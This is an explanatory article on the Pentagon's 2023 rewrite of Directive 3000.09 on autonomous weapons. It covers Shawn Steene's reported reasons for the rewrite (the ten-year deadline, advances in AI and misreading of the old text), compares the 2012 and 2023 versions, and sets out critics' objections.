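# Shawn Steene on why the Pentagon rewrote its autonomous weapons directive in 2023

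## Shawn Steene and the 2012 directive

DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US Defense Department's policy on weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human involvement once someone has switched them on. (An executive order of September 2025 gave the department the secondary name Department of War, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).) Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the directive on November 21, 2012. It was the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). The department amended the directive in 2017 and reissued it on January 25, 2023, cancelling the old version and replacing it with a complete new one.

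Shawn Steene, the civil servant who managed the directive, reportedly gave three reasons for the rewrite. Department rules set a ten-year limit on such documents, AI had advanced a great deal since 2012, and people inside and outside the Pentagon had misunderstood the original text. How convincing those reasons are depends partly on Steene's position in the department and partly on what the 2012 text required.

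### Steene's work at the Pentagon

Steene is a career official who has worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the secretary's civilian staff, since 2000, according to his biography at Articles of War, a West Point blog on the law of armed conflict. Before he worked on weapons, he worked on space policy, including satellite launch and control, orbital debris and strategic stability. He was also responsible for "all space-related issuances", according to the show notes for *The Policy and Law of Lethal Autonomy* (2021), an episode of the US Army podcast The Convergence. An issuance is a formal department policy document, such as a directive or an instruction. This experience is relevant to the first of his three reasons for the 2023 rewrite, because an official who had managed many of these documents would know when they were due for review.

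By the summer of 2018 he had moved to autonomous weapons. On July 20, CNA (2018), a research organization that works for the US military, released a podcast interview that introduced him as the person who "manages" the directive. Steene and his host discussed what the directive "actually means" and some common misconceptions about military AI. The interview came out four and a half years before the department replaced the directive. Steene was also a member of the US delegation to the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

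In 2021 Steene was Senior Force Developer for Emerging Technologies in the office of the under secretary of defense for policy. He worked on policy for autonomous weapons and for directed-energy weapons, such as lasers. He held the same title when he recorded a talk on autonomous weapons policy for a technical meeting that the Naval Postgraduate School publicized. He appeared on the Army podcast with Michael Meier, an Army specialist in the law of war, and the summary in The Convergence does not separate their views. The summary's first point is that current law and policy do not specifically prohibit autonomous weapons.

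By November 2023 Steene was a senior policy advisor on the same two subjects. That month he and Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the Army, published *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), a commentary on non-binding guidelines for military AI that the United States had written and 32 states had endorsed. They disclose in it that Steene had helped to develop the guidelines.

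Readers who followed the rewrite in the press are more likely to remember a different official, Michael Horowitz. He joined the department in April 2022 and became the first director of its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, according to *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy*, the record of an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Horowitz told reporters at a briefing before the new directive's release in January 2023 that it was "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported. He later rose to deputy assistant secretary, and in a 2025 article for War on the Rocks he wrote that his former office had rewritten the directive.

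Horowitz made most of the public case for the rewrite. Steene ranked below him but was already managing the 2012 directive nearly four years before Horowitz arrived. Paul Scharre led the drafting of the original directive and later went through its replacement in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

### The purpose and definitions of the 2012 text

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) is fifteen pages long and has two stated purposes: to set policy and assign responsibilities for autonomous functions in weapons, and to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. An unintended engagement is a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to attack. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The glossary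 defines "failures" even more broadly, to include human error, software mistakes, jamming, decoys, enemy cyber attacks and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

The drafters, then, treated autonomy mainly as a problem of engineering and control. The directive contains no position on whether a machine may ever decide to kill. The department was also under no pressure from its own advisers to hold back. The Defense Science Board had urged the Pentagon that summer to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", as the Federation of American Scientists recalled in a notice the week after the directive's release.

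The directive covered weapons from design to use in combat, and it applied to non-lethal as well as lethal force. It did not cover cyber weapons, unarmed drones, mines, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

Within that scope, almost everything depended on whether a weapon system was autonomous, meaning that once activated it "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by a person. The glossary defines selecting a target as determining that force should be used against a particular target or a specific group of targets. Weapons under human supervision also count as autonomous, because they don't need the operator's approval to attack, even though the operator can watch and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

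A semi-autonomous weapon system is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A person must choose what to attack, but the weapon may search for potential targets, track and identify them, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself in at the end.

The difficult cases are close to that line, and the directive names one of them, the lock-on-after-launch missile. This missile is fired before its seeker has found a target. The seeker switches on in flight, and anything in its field of view at that moment is a possible target. The directive classed these missiles as semi-autonomous as long as crews followed tactics and procedures that maximized the likelihood that only the chosen targets would be in view. The crew chooses the target by deciding where and when to fire, and the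 missile's electronics do not guarantee that choice.

A weapon's category can therefore depend on how a military uses it as well as on how an engineer built it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives examples of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Israel's Harpy drone, which from the early 1990s could detect and destroy enemy radars, arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon two decades before the Pentagon wrote it. The American company Anduril makes drones that can carry out an entire mission alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack, which would make the drones semi-autonomous in practice.

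The glossary did not define some important terms. One was "specific target groups," so it was unclear how loosely an operator could describe a group and still count as having selected it. The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the document.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive required engineers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", its best-known phrase. Because the requirement covers commanders as well as operators, the judgment can come early, in a decision to send a certain weapon to a certain place, and no one has to approve each shot. The directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require that kind of approval, commonly called a "human in the loop", though many people believed it did one or the other. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its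 Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in department policy.

The directive does not define what level of human judgment is appropriate. The US mission to the United Nations defended the omission in 2016. According to Just Security's summary, it argued that the phrase is vague on purpose because the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. That is reasonable, since a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea needs different human oversight from a drone that hunts vehicles in a town. But because the standard is vague, nobody can tell from it alone whether a given weapon meets it.

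The requirements that accompanied the phrase were more concrete. Testers had to check hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. A weapon had to finish its attack within the time its commander intended. If it couldn't, it had to stop or request further input from an operator. Its controls had to be easy for a trained operator to understand, show the state of the system, and include clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Anyone who authorized, directed or operated the weapon had to do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

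### The senior review

Some weapons also needed approval from the top of the department. The process began with a question about intended use. If the use fell into one of three exempt classes, the weapon went through the ordinary procedures for buying arms, with no special approval. The exempt classes were:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not. On an unmanned platform, the design had to ensure that a weapon that lost contact with its operator would not go on to select and attack targets of its own.
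- Autonomous weapons under human supervision that defended a manned base, or a manned platform such as a ship, against attacks that came very fast or in very large numbers. These weapons could not select people as targets.
- Autonomous weapons that used non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for instance some forms of electronic attack.

Anything else needed the senior review, including a lethal autonomous weapon with no supervisor, a supervised one for use in an offensive, and any autonomous weapon meant to select human targets. A semi-autonomous weapon also needed the review if it was carried on a drone and lacked the safeguard against lost communications.

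The military service or agency that wanted the weapon submitted it to three officials: the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the under secretary for policy, and the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics. All three had to approve it twice.

The officials gave the first approval before formal development, when they had little to examine except a design and some plans. They had to make sure the design allowed appropriate levels of human judgment and the weapon would finish, stop or ask for input as its commander intended. They also had to check that its safety and anti-tamper features addressed the risk of failure, that a plan for realistic testing existed, and that lawyers had completed a preliminary review.

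The second approval came before fielding, when troops receive the weapon. By then, the weapon, its controls and the training for it had to have been shown to let people exercise judgment over it. Tests had to have assessed its reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy action. Training and doctrine had to be ready for the units that would use it, and lawyers had to have finished a full review. Commanders in the field also needed a separate approval to modify an approved weapon or use it for a new purpose if that use fell outside the exempt classes.

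In cases of "urgent military operational need," the same three officials could ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review's requirements, except for the legal review. The directive provided no waiver for its general testing rules, which applied to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

Steene and Jenks later summarized the process, which the 2023 version kept in outline: senior officials review autonomous weapons, "with specified exceptions", before formal development and again before fielding. In a 2022 interview for FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review set up in 2012. The exemptions may have covered everything the services wanted, or the prospect of the review may have discouraged them. His remark suggests that Steene's work managing the directive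 had involved interpreting and explaining it far more than putting weapons through review.

### The 2017 amendment

On May 8, 2017, the Department of Defense published an amended version, marked "Change 1". A summary paragraph describes the changes as administrative updates to "organizational titles and references for accuracy". A comparison of the two versions mostly supports this description. The amendment replaced outdated citations, including those to the department's rules on cybersecurity, non-lethal weapons and arms transfers. It did not change the definitions, the standard of human judgment, the exempt classes, the senior review or the waiver. The 2012 policy therefore stayed the same for anyone building or buying a weapon until 2023.

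One deletion in Change 1 went beyond titles and references. The original directive required the department to reissue it, cancel it or certify it as current within five years; otherwise it would expire on November 21, 2022. Change 1 dropped that clause about six months before the five years were up. After that, the directive had no expiry date of its own, and any deadline for a rewrite had to come from the department's general rules on issuances. Both versions required the under secretary for policy, in whose office Steene worked, to review the guidance "as necessary", given "the continual advancement of new technologies and changing warfighter needs".

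## Three reasons for the rewrite: a deadline, advances in AI and misreading

The account of the rewrite attributed to Steene comes without a date, setting or exact wording. His known public explanations of the directive, in the 2018 and 2021 podcasts, came before the rewrite, and his 2023 article with Jenks is mainly about the international guidelines he had helped develop. Other officials, mainly Michael Horowitz, did give all three reasons in public.

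The Department of Defense published two different lists of reasons on the day it released the new directive. Its press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, lists changes in the department, changes in the world, and requirements to reissue directives "within certain time periods". In the same release, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks, who approved the new version, cited "dramatic advances in technology". *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's news story, lists advances in technology, changes in the department's structure and changes in the security environment, but no deadline.

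Neither list includes confusion about the old text, but Horowitz gave that reason at his press briefing the same day. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023), he said one aim was "a common understanding both inside and outside the Pentagon" of what the directive required. In his 2025 War on the Rocks article he put this reason first, writing that the gap in understanding "alone made a refresh worthwhile", before he turned to the war in Ukraine, advances in AI, changes in the department and the ten-year review.

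Horowitz's 2025 list therefore contains all three reasons credited to Steene, plus two more. The match is weak corroboration, because both men worked for the under secretary for policy, whose office was responsible for the directive. But it is good evidence of how that office explained its work.

### The ten-year rule

The deadline came from DoD Instruction 5025.01, the department's rulebook for its policy documents, which it calls issuances. The version in force during the rewrite was the Department of Defense's *DOD Issuances Program* (2016), last amended in 2019. Under it, an issuance nearing the tenth anniversary of its publication "must be reissued if it is still required", and offices had to cancel any they no longer needed.

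The consequence of missing the ten-year deadline depended on when a document was published. For issuances published before March 25, 2012, the date of a memorandum from the deputy secretary, the instruction said only that offices should update or cancel them within ten years. The Directives Division, which publishes the department's issuances, could process newer ones for cancellation on their tenth anniversary unless it approved an extension. The autonomous weapons directive came out eight months after the cutoff, so the stricter rule applied. The ten years ran from the original publication date, so the 2017 amendment did not extend the deadline.

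The directive faced possible cancellation rather than automatic expiry. One paragraph of the instruction made processing such documents for cancellation part of the division's job, while another said that the division "may" do so. An earlier version of the instruction, which the Department of Defense (2012) issued that September, said that the instruction itself would expire after ten years unless someone reissued, cancelled or recertified it within five. The directive had the same kind of clause until the 2017 amendment removed it.

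The directive's tenth anniversary fell on November 21, 2022. The new version took effect 65 days late, on January 25, 2023, and the old one stayed in force until the new one cancelled it. The Directives Division either granted an extension or let the date pass, and the instruction allowed either.

The deadline should not have surprised the policy office, because at the start of every quarter the division sent each office a list of its documents that would fall due in the next 18 months. The directive should have been on that list by July 2021, nine months before Horowitz joined the department. When he first talked about a revision in May 2022, he told FedScoop that directives need "a certain relook every 10 years" and that this made it an opportune time to consider what had happened in AI. The following month, DefenseScoop reported that the update wasn't his decision, because department rules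 required it. After the release, he told Breaking Defense that the timelines of the department's bureaucracy had driven the update.

Those timelines could affect the month of publication as well as the year. Other offices had to approve a draft directive, and under the instruction their approvals were valid for only 60 working days, or about three months, so the Pentagon couldn't then wait long for a better political moment to publish it.

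The anniversary also mattered in practice because cancelling the directive without replacing it would have ended the senior review. Proposals for lethal autonomous weapons would then have needed only the ordinary legal checks and buying procedures. Horowitz plainly thought the review worthwhile, so he could not accept letting the directive lapse.

The rule required a reissue, but the instruction set no minimum amount of new content, so a reissue could have left most of the text alone. An amendment, which the department calls a "change", had to affect less than 25 percent of a document and kept the original publication date. Amending the directive again would therefore not have reset the deadline, even if the policy office had wanted only a few new paragraphs. The deadline explains why the department produced a complete new version around the end of 2022, but it explains very little about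 that version's content.

### Advances in AI

In 2022, the Council on Foreign Relations argued for updating the 2012 directive by pointing to how far AI had advanced. When the department wrote the directive, researchers at Stanford and Google were just working out how a computer could learn to recognize cats in pictures without labeled examples. By 2022, the AI company DeepMind had built Gato, a program that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Over the same decade, a weapon that recognizes its target from a camera image went from a distant prospect to a reasonable engineering proposal.

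One of the 2012 testing rules now looks dated. After any software change, testers had to identify new "operating states" and changes in the weapon's "state transition matrix", a table of the conditions the system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Engineers can draw up such a table for software written as explicit rules. It is much harder to say what the table would contain for a neural network that has learned to tell a tank from a truck, because its behavior comes from millions of numerical settings that nobody wrote by hand.

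The department had also changed its own policies and created new offices. It adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and published a strategy for "responsible AI" in June 2022. Air Force Times (2022) listed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Chief Digital and AI Office among the changes since 2012, along with the services' growing experiments with autonomy. Horowitz likewise told DefenseScoop that neither the ethical principles nor the Chief Digital and AI Office existed when Carter signed the directive.

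The rewrite was partly an administrative update, and some of it was overdue. The senior review depended partly on the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, a job the department split in two in 2018. For almost five years, the directive referred anyone proposing a lethal autonomous weapon to a position that no longer existed. The instruction on issuances required offices to check every year that each document named the right organizations, so the policy office had grounds for a correction long before the directive's tenth anniversary.

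Horowitz qualified the technology argument. At the January briefing he said that "part of the motivation" was to bring the department's AI policies into the directive, but he added that autonomous weapons are "certainly not synonymous with artificial intelligence", as Breaking Defense reported. The definitions in the 2012 text depend on what a weapon does after someone activates it, so they apply equally to a radar-hunting drone from the 1990s and to one that runs a neural network, and they don't go out of date when the software improves. In May 2022 he had already called the directive's fundamental approach sound and predicted that its core would not change much.

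The war in Ukraine strengthened the argument. Horowitz wrote in War on the Rocks that it had shown AI-enabled weapons to be useful, and necessary where electronic warfare cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that loses its link can crash, return home or continue by itself, and only the last of these helps the attacker. This gave the military a reason to want more autonomy, but it became a reason to rewrite the directive only because many people in the military thought the directive was an obstacle.

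### Misreading inside the Pentagon

In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini said that the military did not have "the authority to have a human out of the loop" and that existing policy required a person to authorize the engagement at some point. CSIS quoted him the following year and said he was "simply wrong".

Pelini's mistake is more telling because he helped to decide what counter-drone weapons the military needed. He was in charge of capabilities and requirements at the joint office for defending against small drones, which can attack quickly and in large numbers. The directive's exemption for supervised defensive weapons covered that kind of attack, but Pelini believed that policy ruled out what the exemption expressly allowed.

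Horowitz described the colonel's error as common, writing in War on the Rocks that inside the Pentagon "many believed that autonomous weapon systems were prohibited". That belief would also help explain why nobody had used the senior review by 2022, because an engineer or program manager who thinks a weapon is forbidden has no reason to ask for permission to build it. With no completed reviews, colleagues had little evidence that permission was possible.

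Some of the trouble lay in the text itself. Scharre told Breaking Defense (2023) that the old directive required a review for certain weapons without explaining how to get one: "It wasn't necessarily clear what to do, who do I talk to". His criticism deserves some weight because he had led the drafting of the directive. A careful reading would have corrected Pelini's mistake about what the policy said, but it could still have left an official unsure how to get a review.

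Steene had been trying to clear up the first problem for years. According to the notes for his 2018 CNA interview, he discussed how misconceptions about military AI "can manifest themselves in the UN talks". He and Meier later recorded the Army podcast, which The Convergence released on February 18, 2021 and described as "the ground truth on regulations and directives". Pelini made his remark that month.

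The episode's summary contradicts Pelini. According to The Convergence, law and policy didn't specifically prohibit autonomous weapons, but the weapons had to be able to tell targets from non-combatants and keep attacks proportionate. Operators and supervisors would be held responsible, and department directives allowed for a case-by-case review. None of this shows what Steene thought about a rewrite, which nobody had announced. It does show that he was dealing with the confusion, the third reason on his reported list, four years before the directive's tenth anniversary, so officials didn't invent that reason in 2023 to make a routine update sound more important. The confusion persisted at the anniversary.

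### Misreading outside the Pentagon

The best-known misreading outside the department came from Human Rights Watch, which called the 2012 directive "the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons". Lawfare later described this as a mischaracterization and traced it to the document's ten-year lifespan, which was standard for department directives.

Three senior officials could approve a lethal, unsupervised weapon at any time during the directive's ten years, but it's easy to see why the group read the directive as a ten-year pause. The directive exempted unsupervised weapons from the senior review only if they were non-lethal and aimed at equipment, and it had an end date. The end date was boilerplate, and the department's instruction on how to write issuances had one too.

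Lawfare's correction, however, goes too far in the other direction by describing the original policy as placing no restrictions on development or use. Having to pass the senior review twice is a restriction. That an article written to correct the record could make this mistake suggests the directive was hard to summarize. People kept mistaking it for either a ban or unrestricted permission.

Horowitz wrote in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups seemed to fear instead that the department was "stockpiling killer robots in the basement". He presented this as the outsiders' error and belief in a prohibition as the insiders'. A leading advocacy group's reading of the directive as a moratorium doesn't fit that division, because the group, like Colonel Pelini, thought the directive forbade more than it did.

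Some outside critics understood the directive correctly. When the new version came out, the campaigner Mary Wareham told Breaking Defense that it was "not a policy of self-restraint" and that it helped the United States to develop autonomous weapons within existing legal and ethical rules. Horowitz could hardly have called that a misreading, since he said at his briefing that the directive prohibited no particular weapon. Clearer wording can correct someone who thinks the Pentagon has banned these weapons or is hiding them, but it is unlikely to satisfy someone who understands the policy and wants a ban.

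### Which reason set the date, and which shaped the text

Only the deadline explains why the rewrite came when it did. The confusion was years old by 2022, and Inside Defense wrote that spring that some people had wanted a refresh "for years". The policy office could have made a substantive change to the directive at any time, and it was supposed to review the document annually. When the department revised the text in 2017, it left the disputed language unchanged. AI advanced steadily through the decade, and no single advance in late 2022 would account for the date.

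Reissuing nearly the same document with a new date would have satisfied the ten-year rule, so the deadline doesn't explain what the drafters added or clarified. Going by Horowitz's remarks at the briefing, some additions reflect the department's AI policies and its new AI office, and the clearer language reflects the wish for a common understanding. The new working group, which prepares cases for the senior reviewers, addresses Scharre's complaint about procedure. None of these reasons called for a different policy, and officials didn't claim to have made one. Garamone wrote that the core of the directive was unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023), which thought the directive inadequate, agreed that the new version did not radically change the old one.

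The ten-year deadline for directives is less strict now. Under the Department of War's *DOW Issuances Program*, which replaced the old instruction in January 2026, directives no longer expire, and one nearing ten years "should" be reissued if the department still needs it. The White House ordered the next update to the autonomous weapons policy well before the 2023 directive turned ten. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, gave the secretary 90 days to issue an update and required a review every year after that, explicitly to keep pace with AI.

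## What the 2023 text changed and what its critics say

The 2023 directive is 24 pages long, nine more than the original, but it keeps the best-known provisions. Weapons must still allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and an autonomous weapon is still defined as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention. Scharre, whose notes follow the new text line by line, marked both as unchanged. Most of the added pages deal with AI and with how to get a weapon reviewed. Several changes of only a few words are just as important, and the three reasons don't explain all of them.

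| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text | Reason it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | No mention | Weapons with AI must follow the department's ethical principles and Responsible AI strategy | Advances in AI |
| Changes to an approved weapon | New tests | New tests, and a new senior review if the weapon differs substantially | Advances in AI |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other conditions | None clearly |
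| Applying for a review | No instructions | A flowchart, a working group and a named office | Confusion |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A particular formation, not a type of target | Confusion |
| "Human operator" | Used throughout | "Operator", meaning a person | Confusion, at most |
| Exempt defensive weapons | On site, protecting crewed bases and platforms | Also at a distance, or protecting uncrewed vehicles | None clearly |
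| Waiver | Three officials ask together; legal review always stays | Any one of four officials can ask; no exception for legal review | None |
| Officials' titles | Those of 2012 | Those of 2023 | None |

### AI and modified weapons

The Department of Defense requires the AI in its weapons to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Some of these principles are very general. "Traceable" is more concrete and requires the relevant staff to understand the technology and be able to audit its data and design. "Governable" means that people can switch off a system that behaves in ways they didn't intend. The principles had been department policy since 2020, but the 2023 directive made following them a condition of approval. Before formal development, the senior reviewers must confirm that a plan for following them exists, and before fielding they must confirm that the weapon's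 AI will be consistent with them.

Other additions address the fact that a machine learning system trained under one set of conditions can fail under another. Software that learned to recognize tanks in summer may miss them in snow. Before a weapon is fielded, developers must show that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. They also need a way to monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use. The drafters dropped the requirement for one particular kind of software test and told testers to use the best methods available. They kept the requirement for a state transition matrix, although such a table is hard to draw up for a neural network.

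Scharre called the rule on modified weapons "particularly consequential". The 2012 text required new tests after a change but set no threshold for when a modified weapon needed approval again. Under the 2023 text, an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Adding autonomy to an older weapon also requires a review, unless the result is exempt. Human Rights Watch noted that this could answer an old criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military first flew them unarmed, for surveillance.

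The directive doesn't define "substantially", though. Developers must be able to retrain a weapon quickly, but too large a change to its algorithms sends it back to three senior officials for review. Whether an update needs another review depends largely on how broad the first approval is, so a sensible developer will ask for a broad one.

### Getting a weapon reviewed

The new version answers Scharre's complaint that the old one didn't explain how to get a review. Requests go to the under secretary for policy, for the attention of the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, a job Horowitz held at the time. A military service that isn't sure whether a weapon needs the review can ask the new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group. The group advises the reviewers but doesn't make the decisions. Its members come from the policy, acquisition, research, testing, legal and AI offices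 and from the Joint Staff.

The glossary now also defines when formal development begins and what counts as fielding. For a major program, formal development begins at "Milestone B", when engineers move from maturing the technology to developing a product. For smaller programs, it begins after the preliminary design review. Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use by any route, including a prototype program. Horowitz said the directive doesn't cover earlier laboratory work or field experiments, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023).

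Programs that claim an exemption must now document it before formal development and again before fielding. This change is less visible than the flowchart but may have more effect. Scharre compares it to a box on a form. Under the old rules, the buying process didn't require anyone to ask whether a weapon needed the senior review, so an engineer who had never heard of the directive could miss the question.

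In *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, the Lawfare article that corrected the "moratorium" reading, Lauren Kahn (2023) argues that the rewrite was meant to clarify the directive, not to change it substantially. In her account, the directive had only determined which weapons needed extra scrutiny and had never permitted or banned any type, but some leaders in the department had treated that scrutiny as a barrier. If she is right, the right remedy is to show people which weapons need a review and how to get one. Kahn also credits the drafters with separating AI from autonomy. The directive does have separate rules for weapons that use AI, but its glossary defines neither "AI" nor "autonomy".

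Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association agreed that the procedure was clearer, and told Breaking Defense that the new text was meant "to give a green light to commanders and project managers".

### A loitering munition in the flowchart

Suppose a company develops a loitering munition for the Army, a small drone with a warhead that circles until it finds a target, then crashes into it. An operator launches it toward a ten-kilometer square behind enemy lines. The drone searches for armored vehicles for forty minutes, using a camera and a neural network, and without human approval dives on the first one it recognizes.

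The munition would skip the senior review if the answer to any of four questions in the flowchart were yes. One question is whether an earlier approval covers it or its only intended use is semi-autonomous. The munition is new, so the company would have to argue that it is semi-autonomous because the operator selected a target group, the armored vehicles in the square. The 2023 glossary rules this out because it defines a specific target group as a "discrete group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A type of target doesn't count, even a single model of tank. Here the operator has chosen a type of vehicle and an area to search, but the munition picks which vehicle to strike.

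Two more questions cover supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles. Neither exempts this munition, which searches for targets on enemy ground. Giving the operator a video feed and an abort button wouldn't change that, because supervision alone isn't enough. The fourth question is whether the weapon uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, which this one doesn't because it carries explosives.

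The munition therefore needs the review. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would check that it stays within the time and area its commander intends. They would also check that the way it chooses targets accounts for the risk to everything else in the square, a requirement added in 2023. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment would replace the under secretary for research and engineering in the review.

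Under the 2012 text, the company could have had trouble from the start in classifying its munition, because the text didn't define a specific target group and so didn't settle whether the munition was semi-autonomous. The company might have said it was, comparing it to a lock-on-after-launch missile, which also finds its target in flight. The comparison is weak because a missile crew is supposed to fire when only the chosen targets are likely to be in view, while this munition searches for most of an hour.

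The U.S. government's *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), written for the UN talks, described the case more plainly than the directive did. It lists as a separate use of autonomy the engagement of "specific targets that the commander or operator did not know of" when they activated the weapon. A company that concluded its munition was autonomous still wouldn't have known exactly when formal development began or where to send the request. If it later retrained the network to target supply trucks, the only thing the 2012 text clearly required was new tests. A substantially different set of targets can now require a new review.

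The new definition has its own hard cases. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to take cover. The operator selected a particular formation, but it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for its tanks one by one.

### Wider exemptions and an easier waiver

Some of the new wording on exemptions only clarifies that a weapon with any mode intended to work autonomously needs the review unless another exemption covers it. This matters for systems such as the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, which can run at several levels of autonomy. It also mostly makes up for the drafters' removal of the 2012 safeguard against lost communications on drones, because a drone meant to choose targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode and so needs the review.

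Other edits changed the policy. In 2012, a supervised defensive weapon was exempt only if it protected a crewed base or was aboard the crewed platform it protected. The 2023 text also exempts a weapon that is elsewhere on a network or that protects an uncrewed vehicle. Scharre pointed out that people near the older weapons could shut them down by hand if they malfunctioned. He also noticed that the exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles isn't limited to very fast or massed attacks, as the one for crewed bases and platforms is.

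Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work." He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to defend itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval as long as it didn't target people, though tanks usually have people inside.

Confusion about the old text doesn't explain these wider exemptions. Better networks and drones may have made the exemptions useful, but officials mostly talked about AI, and a Patriot battery can fire automatically without AI. Horowitz described the revision as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", which doesn't fit this part well.

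The waiver is looser too. The Department of Defense's earlier text required three officials to request it together, and now any one of four can. The waiver also no longer makes an exception for the legal review, but this matters less than it seems, because a separate paragraph that the waiver doesn't cover still requires the military services to carry out legal reviews.

The new job titles are easier to explain, because Garamone listed changes in the department's structure as a separate reason for the rewrite. The drafters also replaced "shall" with "will", which an official told campaigners was house style.

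### The case against the directive

Human Rights Watch wants to ban autonomous weapons, so a clearer procedure for approving them doesn't solve what it sees as the main problem. The directive prohibits none of these weapons, even those that target people, and the Pentagon can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The public also can't easily check how the process works. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review. At a briefing for campaigners on January 30, 2023, an unnamed official was asked about past reviews and said he couldn't comment on individual weapons. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the new text "does nothing to curb proliferation".

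The group welcomed the new limits on where a weapon may attack. Some of its objections to the wording are stronger than others. It correctly says that the drafters softened the testing standard, and Scharre agrees. Tests once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, and now they must "provide sufficient confidence". The new phrase is more realistic, because no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in battle, but it also gives program managers more leeway. The glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". How demanding the standard is in practice will depend largely on the minimum thresholds of risk and reliability that the under secretary for research is supposed to oversee.

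Human Rights Watch's criticism of the new definition of "unintended engagement" is less convincing. The old definition covered force "resulting in damage" to unintended targets, and the new one covers any force against them, including a shot that misses. The group fears that reviewers could now ignore a strike that hits its target but wrecks civilian infrastructure nearby, though the definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage.

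The change from "human operator" to "operator" drew a stranger objection. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an article from the Brazilian think tank CEBRI, notes that the glossary defines an operator as "a person" and that a company can be a person in law. It argues that a company could use AI to activate a weapon, so the new wording might one day allow machines to operate machines. Scharre had joked that there was no need to worry about "bots controlling bots". His position is stronger, since the 2012 glossary also defined an operator as a person, which made the word "human" redundant. Still, the directive was meant to reduce misunderstanding, and the edit gave critics a reason for suspicion.

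### Whether "appropriate" is a flaw or a choice

Human Rights Watch also complains that neither version makes clear what level of human judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. The directive does partly settle who decides, because the three officials do so for weapons that need the senior review. For other weapons, the military services must design them to the standard and certify that operators are trained to meet it. But neither version explains what the standard requires.

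The omission was almost certainly deliberate. The U.S. government's *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), another paper for the UN talks, describes the human-judgment requirement as "a deliberate decision to permit weapons" that make targeting "decisions". In a passage quoted in the CEBRI article, the paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function, and because a computer may do some jobs better than a person.

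The rewrite gave the Pentagon an obvious chance to define "appropriate", but it left the word as it was. Horowitz said in 2023 that every change answered a question about the original directive, and officials had certainly been asked what "appropriate" meant. They did define specific target groups, fielding and formal development. They also removed several references to "control", partly because, the unnamed official said, people kept asking how it differed from "judgment".

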